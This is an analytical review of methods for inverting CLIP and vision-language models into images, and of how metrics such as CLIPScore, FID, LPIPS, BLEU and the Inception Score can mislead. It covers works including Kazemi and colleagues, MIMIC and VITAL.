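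For gender, Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images per prompt and used a second CLIP, ViT-B/32, to classify each as a man or a woman. It classified 98 of the images for "A successful student in university" as men. It classified every image of a nurse, kindergarten teacher or midwife as a woman, and at least 97 of the 100 images each for firefighters, construction workers and mechanics as men. When the prompt stated a gender, the classification matched it for at least 98 of every 100 images, so the second CLIP could clearly recognise both. It may still share the first one's associations, and might therefore classify a firefighter whose face is hidden as a man. The printed examples for the student prompt do show men, so shared bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

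The most troubling finding was that harmless prompts, including "A beautiful landscape", produced sexual imagery. Kazemi and colleagues ran 100 inversions for each of nine celebrity names, five female and four male, and counted the images that the safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged. With OpenAI's original CLIP, the checker flagged on average 66 of 100 images for the women and 14 for the men. The averages were 17 and 10.5 for the same architecture trained on LAION-2B, a public dataset, and 37 and 11 when it was trained on the smaller LAION-400M.

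This comparison is good evidence that the images carry information about the target model. Only the model changed, while the prompts, penalties and augmentations stayed the same, so the differences must come from the models. The checker's mistakes could distort the counts, particularly because it also relies on CLIP embeddings, but a constant bias in the checker would not explain why the counts fell with a different training set.

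Kazemi and colleagues also checked some of this without inversion, by comparing embeddings with a list of 11,913 words. Many sexual terms were close to the name of one actress, and several were among the 200 words closest to an ordinary photograph of her. The landscape result has weaker support, because the 20 words closest to "A beautiful landscape" were all harmless and obscene words appeared only near the embedding of the inverted image. The search may have found an unusual region of CLIP's embedding space that has little to do with how CLIP handles real landscapes. Kazemi and colleagues caution that behaviour seen in inversions may not appear in normal use of CLIP.

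### Inversion with a photographic prior

In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) wanted to produce more realistic images without training an image generator. They changed the weights of an implicit neural representation, a small network that takes a position in the image and outputs the colour there, instead of changing pixels directly. Their method has four steps.

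1. Search a large collection of captioned photographs for the caption closest to the prompt, and take its photograph.
2. Blur that photograph and train the small network to reproduce it. During this training, disturb the network's weights slightly, so that later changes are less likely to ruin the picture.
3. Correct the target. CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy slightly different regions, so a text embedding is a poor target for an image. Take the 256 caption–image pairs nearest to the prompt, with caption embeddings $E_T$ and image embeddings $E_I$, and find the orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that minimises $\|R E_T - E_I\|_F$. Multiply the prompt's embedding by $R$.
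4. For 400 steps, render the image, make 32 altered copies, average their CLIP embeddings and adjust the small network to bring the average closer to the target. An extra term pulls the result towards the embeddings of a few similar photographs. The adjustments start with the layers that control coarse shapes and move on to those that control detail.

This prior is much stronger than a smoothness penalty because the search starts from a blurred photograph of a similar scene, so some of the recognisable content could come from the photograph. To test this, D'Orazio and colleagues started from the wrong photograph, such as a lake for a prompt about oranges in a bowl. The images still matched the prompt, and the lake mainly affected layout and colour. This suggests that CLIP supplied most of the content, though they judged the images by eye and used a handful of prompts.

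The main comparison uses images generated for 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. In the table, CLIPSIM is the raw cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and caption, multiplied by 100. DAS is another method that inverts CLIP without retraining it.

| Method | CLIPSIM (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
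|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | 61.4 | 140.1 | 4.8 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues, random start, no photographs | 46.9 | 92.7 | 9.5 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues, full method | 38.6 | 72.5 | 9.5 |
| DAS, optimised on three CLIPs | 36.9 | 121.6 | 8.4 |
| DAS, optimised on one CLIP | 22.7 | 161.8 | 5.7 |

The older method has by far the highest CLIPSIM, but the lowest Inception Score and the second-worst FID. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute its high CLIPSIM to overfitting to the target embedding, which is plausible. Its score of 61.4 is a cosine of 0.614, whereas Hessel and colleagues generally found cosines of no more than about 0.4 for real photographs and their captions. An image that scores far higher than real photographs probably does so for some reason other than showing the scene well.

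Removing parts of the method had a similar effect. On 1,000 captions, the full method had a CLIPSIM of 38.8 and an FID of 107.1. This FID is higher than the one in the table, probably because the sample is smaller. Three of the four reduced versions scored higher on CLIPSIM, between 43.0 and 49.5, but worse on FID, between 111.3 and 121.0. Two of those three lacked two parts, so the results don't isolate the effect of each part. The fourth version, which optimised coarse and fine layers together, did worse than the full method on both measures.

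The inversion ran on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but D'Orazio and colleagues do not say which version of CLIP computed CLIPSIM. The score of 61.4 suggests that it was the inverted model or a closely related one, but 22.7 is surprisingly low for DAS images if they were optimised against the same model that scored them. Without knowing which version was used, we can't treat the CLIPSIM column as independent evidence that the images show what the captions describe.

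D'Orazio and colleagues also present their method as a tool for interpretability, for example to see how CLIP responds to "This is not a photo of a dog". The three metrics don't measure how useful the method is for that purpose. They support this use only with example images, and don't test whether the images help anyone predict what CLIP will do.

### A different CLIP as judge

The usual remedy is to score the images with a different CLIP. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) measured how well scores carry over from one CLIP to another. They made drawings for 100 prompts using ViT-B/32 and CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts a set of curves until CLIP matches the drawing with a prompt. Two other CLIPs, a ConvNeXt and a ViT-H/14, were then used to pick each drawing's prompt from the 100, a task where guessing would succeed 1% of the time. They repeated the test with CLIPAG, a version of ViT-B/32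 that they had trained to resist small changes to its input.

| Drawings optimised on | Augmentations | ConvNeXt: cosine × 100 | ConvNeXt: right prompt | ViT-H/14: cosine × 100 | ViT-H/14: right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | no | 27.1 | 2% | 18.1 | 1% |
| Standard CLIP | yes | 35.4 | 31% | 31.6 | 70% |
| CLIPAG | no | 32.1 | 19% | 26.3 | 32% |
| CLIPAG | yes | 36.0 | 52% | 32.0 | 72% |

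Without augmentations, the drawings made with standard CLIP contained almost nothing that the other two models could use to identify the prompt. Scoring with a different CLIP model therefore catches failures that scoring with the original cannot.

Testing whether the model could pick the right prompt from a list of rivals showed the failure much more clearly than average cosine did. ConvNeXt's average cosine was 27.1 for the failed drawings and 35.4 for those made with augmentations. A reader who saw only the 27.1 might take it for a moderate match, but ConvNeXt picked the right prompt just twice in 100 attempts. The CLIP model used for scoring also made a large difference. On the same drawings, one was right 31% of the time and the other 70%.

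Scoring with a second CLIP does not reveal errors that both models share. Many CLIPs have overlapping training data, so a stereotype in that data could lead both to give the same image a high score. The models can also be related less obviously, as when the target is a larger vision-language model built around an encoder from the same family as the scoring model. False positives can carry over between ordinary classifiers too.

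### Adversarially trained CLIP models

Adversarial training exposes a network to small, deliberately harmful changes to its input and teaches it to give nearly the same output anyway. This leaves fewer meaningless image changes that raise the cosine similarity during inversion.

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a plain grey image and searched for one whose embedding matched that of a photograph. Standard CLIP produced only noise, while an adversarially trained CLIP produced images with the right content. Kazemi and colleagues had obtained recognisable images from standard CLIP, but they used augmentations and a smoothness penalty, so adversarial training seems to partly substitute for those priors.

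Adversarial training also brought CLIP closer to human judgements of similarity. In a test like the one behind LPIPS, but with larger images, ViT-B/32 matched people's choices in 85.1% of cases before adversarial training and 91.1% afterwards. On the LPIPS patches, agreement rose from 69.1% to 74.1%. These tests compare images with other images, so the results support a better version of LPIPS rather than a better CLIPScore.

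*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) tested a resistant model, CLIP-JEM, as a judge of images against text. Ganz and Elad combined adversarial training with a second task that suits inversion particularly well. Throughout training, they synthesised images by optimising against the model itself and trained it to score them below real captioned photographs.

They scored three kinds of image against instructions for editing a photograph: the results of Imagic, a good editing program; the unedited photographs; and pure noise.

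| Image | Standard CLIP | CLIP-JEM |
|---|---|---|
| Edited by Imagic | 0.303 | 0.202 |
| Unedited photograph | 0.274 | 0.181 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.091 |

Standard CLIP gives noise about two-thirds of the score it gives a properly edited picture, and CLIP-JEM gives it less than half. Both give the unedited photograph about 90% of the edited picture's score. On these figures, CLIP-JEM is better at rejecting images that show nothing, but no better at telling whether a clear photograph shows the requested change. CLIP-JEM also kept the original order after small deliberate changes to the pixels, whereas standard CLIP then scored the noise and the unedited photographs above the pictures edited with Imagic.

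Another test mixed random noise into the edited pictures. As the noise increased, standard CLIP's score rose at first, whereas CLIP-JEM's fell. CLIP-JEM is therefore better suited to scoring inversions, which often contain leftover noise. However, these tests used known damage rather than human ratings, so they don't show that CLIP-JEM ranks decent images as people would. Its cosine similarities are also lower throughout, so they can't be compared with ordinary CLIPScores.

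The same paper contains a hint that CLIP scores may be inflated when the scoring model shares an architecture with the model used to make the images. Ganz and Elad trained four sizes of CLIP-JEM, generated images with each and scored them with a standard ViT-B/32. The images from the version that was itself a ViT-B/32 had the highest CLIPSIM, 34.5, and by far the worst FID, 68.3. The three ConvNeXt versions had CLIPSIMs of 31.6 to 33.5 and FIDs of 23.4 to 34.8. The four models also differed in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

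Adversarially trained models are safer to use for scoring images than as substitutes for the model being studied. Inverting an adversarially trained CLIP produces better-looking pictures than inverting standard CLIP, but those pictures come from a network with different weights. Croce and colleagues' preferred training method keeps the new embeddings of ordinary images close to the original ones, which makes it more reasonable to apply conclusions about such images to standard CLIP. It gives no such assurance for unusual inputs, where adversarial training deliberately changes the model. The noise produced by inverting standard CLIP is useless as a picture, but it accurately shows that standard CLIP responds to patterns people cannot interpret.

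## MIMIC: scoring images inverted from vision-language models

A judge can also be related to a target model that is much larger than CLIP. A vision-language model takes an image and a text and answers in text. An image encoder, often taken from a CLIP model, turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model processes those vectors together with the text. *MIMIC* (Jain and Stergiou, 2025) proposed picturing what such a model has learned about a concept by searching for an image that makes the model answer with the concept's name.

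The MIMIC paper appeared in August 2025, and a heavily revised version with different models, metrics and numbers followed in April 2026. In both versions the full method scores well above its simplest form, but the details of the search and the scores make it hard to defend the conclusion that the full method gives a better view into the model.

### From a question to an image

Along with the image, which starts as random pixels, the model receives a question that offers two answers, the target concept and a negative one. For a tiger, the prompt asks what the image shows and lists "a. tiger" and "b. dog". At each position of its answer, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The first loss concerns only the position $i$ where the target's name belongs:

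$$L_{\text{token}} = -\log p_i(\text{target})$$

The loss is about 4.6 if "tiger" has a probability of 0.01 there, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. The loss has no separate term for the negative concept, but a higher probability for "tiger" leaves less available for it.

This loss is easy to satisfy. The question already contains the word "tiger", so the image only has to make the model choose that name over one other, and a pattern that no person would recognise may be enough. The template also lists the target first, so a language model that tends to pick first options would need even less from the image. Jain and Stergiou tried three wordings of the question for "dock", "magnetic compass" and "obelisk", and the main features stayed the same, but all three wordings named the target before the negative concept.

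A second loss compares activations in the image encoder with those for real photographs:

$$L_{\text{stat}} = \sum_l \Big( \|\mu_l(x) - \bar\mu_l\|^2 + \|\sigma_l(x) - \bar\sigma_l\|^2 \Big)$$

Here $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l(x)$ are the mean and variance of the activations in layer $l$ for the synthesised image. The reference values $\bar\mu_l$ and $\bar\sigma_l$ come from photographs of the target concept, taken from ImageNet in the April version. When the target is a tiger, the search therefore moves the image's activation statistics towards those of tiger photographs.

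The remaining terms are regularisers, penalties that contain no information about tigers. One smooths colour across the borders between patches, the small squares into which the encoder divides the image. Another combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values. The last, $R_V$, seems to have changed between versions. In the August 2025 version, it matched the stored channel averages of a separate classifier, which Jain and Stergiou call the verifier. In the April 2026 version, they describe it as a penalty on high-frequency noise inside each patch and mention no second network.

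The program adds up these terms, each with its own weight, and changes the pixels to lower the total. In the first version, the weights were different for each concept. For the April version, Jain and Stergiou ran a single three-hour automatic search for good weights and then kept them fixed.

The paper's case for combining the terms is reasonable. The token loss pushes the model's answer towards the target, but it doesn't keep the encoder's activations close to those produced by images of real tigers. Matching the statistics brings the activations closer to them, and the regularisers remove noise and visible seams between patches. All of this helps if the aim is an image that people can interpret.

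### Two sets of results

The August experiments inverted LLaVA-1.5, which joined the CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder to the language model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. On their project page, Jain and Stergiou report headline figures of 41.25% top-1 accuracy and a CLIPScore of 27.42 for the full method.

These results cover five concepts (goldfish, golden retriever, tiger, pretzel and corn) and 120 images. The 41.25% figure can't be a simple proportion of 120 images, since that would be 49.5 images. It must be another kind of average or come from a different number of images.

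With the token loss alone, accuracy was 0.0% and CLIPScore was 23.54. Also matching the encoder's statistics and smoothing the patch borders raised accuracy to 15.83% and CLIPScore to 27.21. Adding the pixel penalties raised CLIPScore to its highest value, 27.67, and adding the verifier's statistics lowered it to the final 27.42.

Between the version with smoothed patches and the full method, accuracy rose from 15.83% to 41.25%, but CLIPScore rose by only 0.21. Judging by CLIPScore alone, the last two terms would seem hardly to matter.

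The April experiments used four language models trained on visual instructions and averaged the results over 1,000 targets. The results table reports FID, LPIPS, the Inception Score and CLIPScore, but not accuracy. All four metrics improve at both steps for every model. CLIPScore and FID were as follows.

| Language model | CLIPScore, token loss only | CLIPScore, with encoder statistics | CLIPScore, full method | FID, token loss only | FID, with encoder statistics | FID, full method |
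|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 21.84 | 26.58 | 29.43 | 421.63 | 317.45 | 178.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.64 | 26.72 | 30.51 | 469.42 | 340.08 | 184.56 |
| Vicuna-7B | 21.44 | 27.64 | 29.17 | 404.51 | 326.78 | 162.92 |
| Vicuna-13B | 22.38 | 25.86 | 32.50 | 389.45 | 277.63 | 145.19 |

Both versions include a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters, but the rise from 27.42 to 29.43 doesn't show that the method improved. The number of concepts grew from five to 1,000, and at least one regulariser appears to differ.

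### Which classifier named the goldfish?

The first version of the paper is inconsistent about which classifier produced the 41.25% accuracy, which means more if that classifier had no part in the search. The caption of the results table attributes the accuracy to the verifier, a ResNet whose stored averages entered the loss through $R_V$. The paragraph on metrics cites MobileNetV2, another classifier, but an appendix on ViT-B/16, a plain image classifier, calls MobileNetV2 a "verifier" too.

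If the ResNet scored the images, the accuracy is probably somewhat inflated. The search had already pushed each image towards the range of activity that the same ResNet shows on ordinary photographs, which probably makes the images easier for it to classify. This effect is limited, because averages over all the ResNet's training photographs contain little about goldfish in particular, and the search never directly raised its goldfish output. The accuracy is therefore more informative than if the search had optimised the same output used for scoring. If MobileNetV2 scored the images, the accuracy is less affected by this bias.

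In either case, the accuracy is the more useful of the two headline numbers because it has a known floor. Guessing among 1,000 classes would succeed 0.1% of the time, and the images made with the token loss alone scored zero. It lacks a ceiling, because the same classifier's accuracy on photographs of the same five concepts isn't reported alongside it.

The ViT-B/16 appendix reports a top-1 accuracy of 53.13% for "dog", or 17 of a batch of 32 images. ImageNet has classes for dog breeds but none called simply "dog", and Jain and Stergiou don't explain whether any breed counted as correct. If any breed did count, an image could match any of more than a hundred classes, which is far easier than matching a single class such as "goldfish".

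Neither version had people judge the images, although work on privacy shows that this is feasible for inverted vision-language models. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* reports user studies on three datasets of faces and dogs, in which people accepted between 53.42% and 61.21% of the reconstructions as showing the same identity as the private photographs.

### CLIPScore without a zero or a ceiling

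A CLIPScore of 27.42 is impossible on Hessel and colleagues' scale, where good matches score below 1. The number is most likely 100 times the cosine, which is how Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, the documentation for a software implementation of the metric, defines the score. If so, the cosine is 0.274, which corresponds to about 0.69 on the original scale. It is unknown whether Jain and Stergiou used this software.

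The April text gives no CLIPScore for random noise, so it doesn't show what a worthless image would score. In an example from Lightning AI, an image of random pixels scores 24.4 against "a photo of a cat" with CLIP ViT-B/16. In Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion score 34.9 and 36.2. If these figures applied to MIMIC, the usable part of the scale would run from about 24 to about 36, and 29.43 would be a little below the middle.

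The example scores don't transfer exactly to MIMIC, because the examples use other prompts and a different CLIP model can shift every cosine similarity. In the April table, the token loss alone gives scores between 20.64 and 22.38, below the score of pure noise in Lightning AI's example, so MIMIC's own floor is probably lower than 24.

In the first version, the images made with the token loss alone provide an unintended baseline. They had a CLIPScore of 23.54, which is 86% of the final 27.42, though the classifier recognised none of them. Only the remaining 3.9 points can reflect what the other terms contributed, and readers can't tell this from the final score alone.

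MIMIC also lacks an upper reference score. Scoring ImageNet photographs of the same 1,000 targets with the same CLIP and the same wording would show how much room for improvement remained. If the photographs averaged 30, CLIPScore could barely distinguish them from MIMIC's images for LLaMA3-8B, which score 29.43, whereas an average of 36 would leave a large gap. Differences between the models are also hard to interpret without such reference scores. Vicuna-13B has the highest final CLIPScore, 32.50, but this is poor evidence that the larger model has clearer visual concepts, because it had the lowest score of the four one step earlier.

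The wording of the text can change CLIPScore about as much as the method does. In the August appendix, Jain and Stergiou lengthened the target sentence for "goldfish" and made eight images for each length. CLIPScore rose from 24.1 to 28.2, though they describe the images as visually consistent. They interpret the rise as stronger alignment between the image and the text, but CLIPScore depends on both, so if the images barely changed, the longer text may account for most of the rise. The 4.1-point gain is more than half of what the full method added for LLaMA3-8B in April.

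The first system's scores may also be circular, like those of images optimised against CLIP. Its encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14, which is also the default scoring model in Lightning AI's software. If that model computed the scores, the statistics loss had used the scoring model's own layers to shape the images.

### Where the stripes come from

The August appendix describes how the images changed as each term was added. With the token loss alone, they were noisy and incoherent for every concept. Jain and Stergiou suggest that the image encoder and language model in systems such as LLaVA are only loosely aligned, so little feedback from the text reaches the visual features. The tiger's striped textures and the goldfish's body shape appeared once the search began matching the encoder's statistics to those of real photographs.

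So the recognisable content appeared with the term that uses photographs of the concept. The April numbers mostly fit this. Adding the statistics accounted for 62% of the total rise in CLIPScore for both LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B and 80% for Vicuna-7B, but only 34% for Vicuna-13B. Some of the improvement in the other scores is also unsurprising. FID compares means and covariances in a different network, so a loss that matches means and variances can be expected to lower it.

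MIMIC can be partly defended because the target model's own encoder computes the reference statistics, even though they come from photographs. If the encoder discarded all information about whiskers, matching its statistics would not restore them. The images therefore carry some information about the encoder, namely which properties of tiger photographs survive in its averages.

But that is a much narrower finding than a picture of what the whole vision-language model has learned about "tiger". The language model influences the image only through the token loss, which Jain and Stergiou report produces noise on its own. The token loss may still help when combined with the other terms. Testing this would require running the search with the statistics and regularisers but without the token loss. Both versions start with the token loss and add the other terms, so neither includes this run. If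 the images and scores came out the same, the method would be showing ImageNet photographs as summarised by an image encoder, and the language model would have contributed nothing.

A more demanding test would combine the token "tiger" with the statistics of goldfish photographs. If the resulting image showed a goldfish, its content would have come from the photographs. D'Orazio and colleagues did something similar when they started their inversions from the wrong photograph and found that the images still matched the prompt. A related control would use a model that hasn't learned the concept, such as one whose language model has random weights. If its images scored nearly as well, the scores could hardly measure whether a model has learned the concept.

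The April text mentions that a generator can supply the statistics, so nobody has to collect photographs. The method still relies on outside knowledge, which then comes from the generator. The appendix of the first version does not test this option, but it does test another change to the statistics loss.

Instead of squared differences, this variant treats the activations as normally distributed and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the synthesised image's distribution and that of the real photographs. For a single activation, with $\sigma$ now standing for the standard deviation, this is

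$$\log\frac{\bar\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \bar\mu)^2}{2\bar\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Dividing by $\bar\sigma^2$ gives errors in the mean more weight where real photographs of the concept vary little. CLIPScore rose from 26.91 to 32.09 for the goldfish and from 27.00 to 30.79 for corn, with smaller gains for the golden retriever and the pretzel. The tiger's score barely changed, from 30.05 to 30.04. The average over the five concepts rose from 27.8 to 30.4.

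Both sets of images came from the same vision-language model, but the search matched the photographs' statistics differently for each. The average gain of about 2.6 points is nearly as large as the 2.85 points that the regularisers added for LLaMA3-8B in April. The KL runs may also have used different weights and a different number of steps, so the divergence may not account for the whole gain. Either way, CLIPScore rose with no change in what there was to learn about the model. Jain and Stergiou kept the squared differences, despite the lower scores, to stay consistent with earlier inversion methods and to save computation.

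### LPIPS with no photograph to match

A concept has no original image, so in the April version Jain and Stergiou computed LPIPS between the synthesised images and real ones from LAION-5B, a large public collection of images and captions. They averaged it over the 1,000 targets. For LLaMA3-8B the average distance falls from 1.71 to 0.98 and then to 0.73. They don't describe how they paired each synthesised image with a real one.

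The pairing matters because LPIPS subtracts activations position by position. A photograph of a tiger facing left is therefore far from one of a tiger facing right, though both depict the concept equally well. If the reference is an arbitrary tiger photograph, much of the distance comes from pose, background and lighting, which no inversion could have predicted. In that case, the fall from 1.71 to 0.73 mostly reflects images that are less noisy and closer in colour and texture to photographs in general.

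Two further comparisons would make the LPIPS score more useful. The first is the average distance between two real photographs of the same concept. If this were 0.7, a score of 0.73 would be about as good as possible, but if it were 0.5, the synthesised images would still be far off. The second is the distance from a synthesised tiger to photographs of other things, such as teapots and docks. LPIPS would be evidence about the concept only if the synthesised tiger were clearly closer to photographs of tigers than to these.

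### An Inception Score below the minimum

The April table gives an Inception Score of 0.95 for Vicuna-13B with the token loss alone. This is impossible because the minimum score is 1, which *Poolformer* (2025) describes as the result for a classifier that always makes the same prediction.

A score of 0.95 would need an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of about −0.05, but a divergence is never negative. The gap is too large to come from rounding, so a typing error or a fault in the calculation is more likely. The other three models score between 1.03 and 1.21 at the same stage, so the true value was probably close to 1 and the order of the rows would not change. The error is still a reason for some caution about the rest of the column.

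The values in that column are also puzzling. The full method scores 5.38 for LLaMA3-8B, and what this means depends on which images went into the calculation. If all 1,000 targets went in together, 5.38 would be a very low score for images that are supposed to show 1,000 different things. A classifier that confidently put each image in its own class would give a score near 1,000, while confident predictions spread evenly over only about five classes would give a score near 5.38.

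The paper describes its results as averages over the targets, so each target may have had its own Inception Score. In that case a higher score would not be better, although the table marks it as such. If every image for "tiger" unmistakably showed one, the classifier would make the same prediction each time and the score would be 1. A rise from 1.21 to 5.38 would mean that images of the same concept had come to look like several different classes.

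A high Inception Score would not have been strong evidence of image quality either. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) describes images that scored 900.15 out of a possible 1,000, when the best published scores were around 10. The images came from an ordinary image generator and had been slightly altered to raise the score, but they looked no more natural than before.

### Matching the model's own words

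Both versions also score text, using BLEU. After the search, the vision-language model describes the finished image, and BLEU measures how many of the words and short word sequences in its description also occur in the target text. BLEU comes from machine translation, where the reference is a human translation that the system cannot influence. In MIMIC, the search has changed the image to make the model produce the target text. A high BLEU therefore shows that the optimisation worked, and even an image of coloured static would get the maximum score if it made the model produce that text.

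BLEU can be high even when the optimisation fails on the word that names the concept. For the goldfish, the first version of the MIMIC paper used target sentences of four, five and seven words, such as "It is a goldfish", and reported BLEU scores of 0.749, 0.799 and 0.857. These are almost exactly 3/4, 4/5 and 6/7. In the printed examples, the model reproduces every word of the template but outputs "fishfish" instead of "goldfish". BLEU rises with length because longer templates contain more words that the model reproduces regardless of the concept.

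The April version reports BLEU between 0.928 and 0.945 for texts of up to four words and for longer ones, and also reports two similar measures, METEOR and ROUGE-L. These values are higher, but they share the same problem, because the evaluation uses the target model, whose answer the search has already optimised.

When the targets were freer descriptions of the goldfish, BLEU fell to 0.444 and 0.521, while Jain and Stergiou report that CLIPScore and top-1 accuracy rose. This suggests that BLEU does not measure how well an image captures the concept. It probably fell because a sentence about glossy scales and bulging eyes is harder to reproduce word for word than "It is a goldfish".

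### Jerseys for a rugby ball

The most interesting results in the April version are qualitative. The image for "rugby ball" shows sports jerseys and shorts, and the one for "barn" contains prairie. If the model uses clothing as a cue, it should be more likely to answer "rugby ball" for a photograph of players in jerseys with no ball in sight. This prediction about the model's behaviour doesn't follow from the definition of a rugby ball, and it could turn out to be false.

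None of the scores measures such a discovery. FID, LPIPS and the Inception Score do not use the label. CLIPScore could fall because the jersey takes up space a ball might have filled, or rise because CLIP has the same association, but neither change would show whether the target model relies on jerseys. The macaw's green and red feathers and the bookshelves in the library probably improve the scores more, but they reveal less because anyone would expect them.

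The jerseys could also have come from the statistics loss, without any contribution from the language model. That loss used averages from ImageNet photographs of the target, and photographs of rugby balls often include the people playing with them. Repeating the search with statistics from photographs of rugby balls on a plain background would help to distinguish between the two explanations. If the jerseys still appeared, the association would more likely come from the model.

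Jain and Stergiou also tried finding attributes from the model's answers. They told Mistral-7B that an image showed a minibus and asked for its main characteristic. Its answer was wheels and a windshield, and they synthesised images for those two words. The features therefore come from the target model. But a language model can produce this answer from text alone, so the answer doesn't establish that it uses wheels to recognise a minibus in a photograph. Covering the wheels in real photographs and checking whether the model still outputs "minibus" would test that directly, but neither version of the work includes such an experiment.

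## VITAL: class images judged by the network, by CLIP and by people

Like MIMIC, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses photographs of the target concept to shape its images, but its evaluation is much more thorough. It synthesised images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on five networks and had them judged by the target model, by a CLIP model that was not used in the search, and by people. It also scored real photographs with the same CLIP model for comparison.

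### DeepInversion and MACO

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with several older methods, two of which matter most here. DeepInversion was developed to copy a network's abilities into a new network without the original training photographs. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) started from noise and raised the target model's output for a class. They penalised rough images and activations whose channel means and variances differed from the all-class averages the model had stored in training. They applied these averages to a whole batch of images together, so individual images could still differ.

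Yin and colleagues tested the images made on a ResNet-50 by running four other ImageNet classifiers on them. These classifiers assigned 80.1% to 94.4% of the images to the intended class, but only 6.7% to 28.0% when the images were made without the stored averages. The ResNet-50 itself classified every image in both sets correctly. The Inception Score was 60.6 with the averages and 6.2 without them.

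A new network was also trained on 140,000 of the images, with the original network's outputs as labels. It reached 73.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.26% for the original network. This is impressive, but it doesn't show that the images depict what the original network has learned, since ordinary photographs from MS-COCO worked better than DeepInversion's images in shorter training runs of equal length (72.3% versus 68.0%).

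Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). An older method, which Görgün and colleagues call Fourier, searches over both. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and searches only over the phases. This is a weak prior, because every class gets the same magnitudes.

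Fel and colleagues scored MACO images by their distance from real photographs of the class in a network's intermediate layers, by FID computed with Inception-v3, and by the accuracy of six other classifiers. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 48% to 97% on MACO images, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. They also ran a prediction test with people. They caution that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network. An image that reveals a spurious cue, which merely tends to appear with the object, may have to look unnatural and would then score worse on their measures.

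### Matching sorted activations

DeepInversion and MACO both raise the target model's output for the class. VITAL makes a class image without using that output, by searching for an image whose activations inside the model are distributed like those of 50 photographs of the class. In ResNet50, each channel of a layer has an activation at every position in the image, and VITAL treats each channel's activations as a list.

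1. Run the 50 photographs through the target model, sort each channel's activations from smallest to largest, and average the sorted lists over the photographs.
2. Run the current image through the model and rank its activations in the same channel.
3. Set each position's goal to the averaged value of the same rank, and change the pixels to reduce the squared differences.

For example, suppose a channel has the activations 2, 0, 5 and 1 at four positions, and the averaged list from the photographs is 0, 1, 3, 4. The largest activation, 5, gets the goal 4, the next largest, 2, gets the goal 3, and the other two are already right. The loss is $(1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5$. With $a_{c,(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest activation in channel $c$, $D$ positions, $C$ channels and $N$ photographs $x_n$, the loss for one layer is

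$$L = \frac{1}{CD}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Big(a_{c,(i)}(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{c,(i)}(x_n)\Big)^2$$

The program adds up this loss over five layers, from early ones that represent colours and textures to late ones that represent shapes. Görgün and colleagues prefer this loss to matching means and variances because real activations often don't follow a bell curve. The method also discourages the repeated eyes and snouts of older feature visualisations, since a picture with twenty dog faces has far more high activations than a photograph with one.

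However, sorting discards positions, so the loss hardly constrains where a tiger's parts are, except through layers whose channels respond to whole arrangements of parts. This probably explains the failures that Görgün and colleagues report. VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, such as an ambulance, and gives the Persian cat an unrealistic structure.

For inner neurons, VITAL also weights activations by relevance, because many channels are active in the reference photographs without contributing to the neuron under study. If a neuron that detects ears often fires in pictures with grass, for example, plain matching would put grass in the image. Görgün and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the neuron and divides its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. They multiply each activation by its relevance before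 sorting, which removes most of the grass.

The class images in the main comparison did not use this weighting. When Görgün and colleagues tried it on the mushroom class "agaric", only the cap and the colour of the spores remained. They describe a trade-off between making images interpretable to people and keeping them faithful to the model's reasoning. The agaric version they scored favours interpretability and includes a stem that seems to matter little to the classifier.

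### When the target model and CLIP disagree

Görgün and colleagues made three images per class with each method. ResNet50, DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The two ViT models are vision transformers, which process the image as a sequence of patches. PII, another inversion method, relies on random augmentations. Each cell shows the target model's accuracy followed by CLIP zero-shot accuracy, both in per cent. Where a method had several settings, the table uses the one with the highest CLIP accuracy.

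| Images | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | ConvNeXt | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30 / 6.73 | 15.53 / 4.87 | 60.07 / 2.77 | 25.30 / 1.67 | 17.03 / 10.30 |
| MACO | 29.43 / 12.87 | 9.20 / 9.33 | 66.07 / 7.20 | 44.33 / 3.93 | 24.87 / 17.53 |
| PII | 100 / 17.53 | 100 / 11.00 | 100 / 1.97 | 100 / 15.70 | 100 / 38.47 |
| DeepInversion | 100 / 29.90 | 100 / 10.00 | – | – | – |
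| VITAL | 99.90 / 66.62 | 99.93 / 58.70 | 99.97 / 63.53 | 99.80 / 68.17 | 89.60 / 55.97 |
| Real photographs | – / 69.11 | – / 70.64 | – / 65.66 | – / 64.78 | – / 65.83 |

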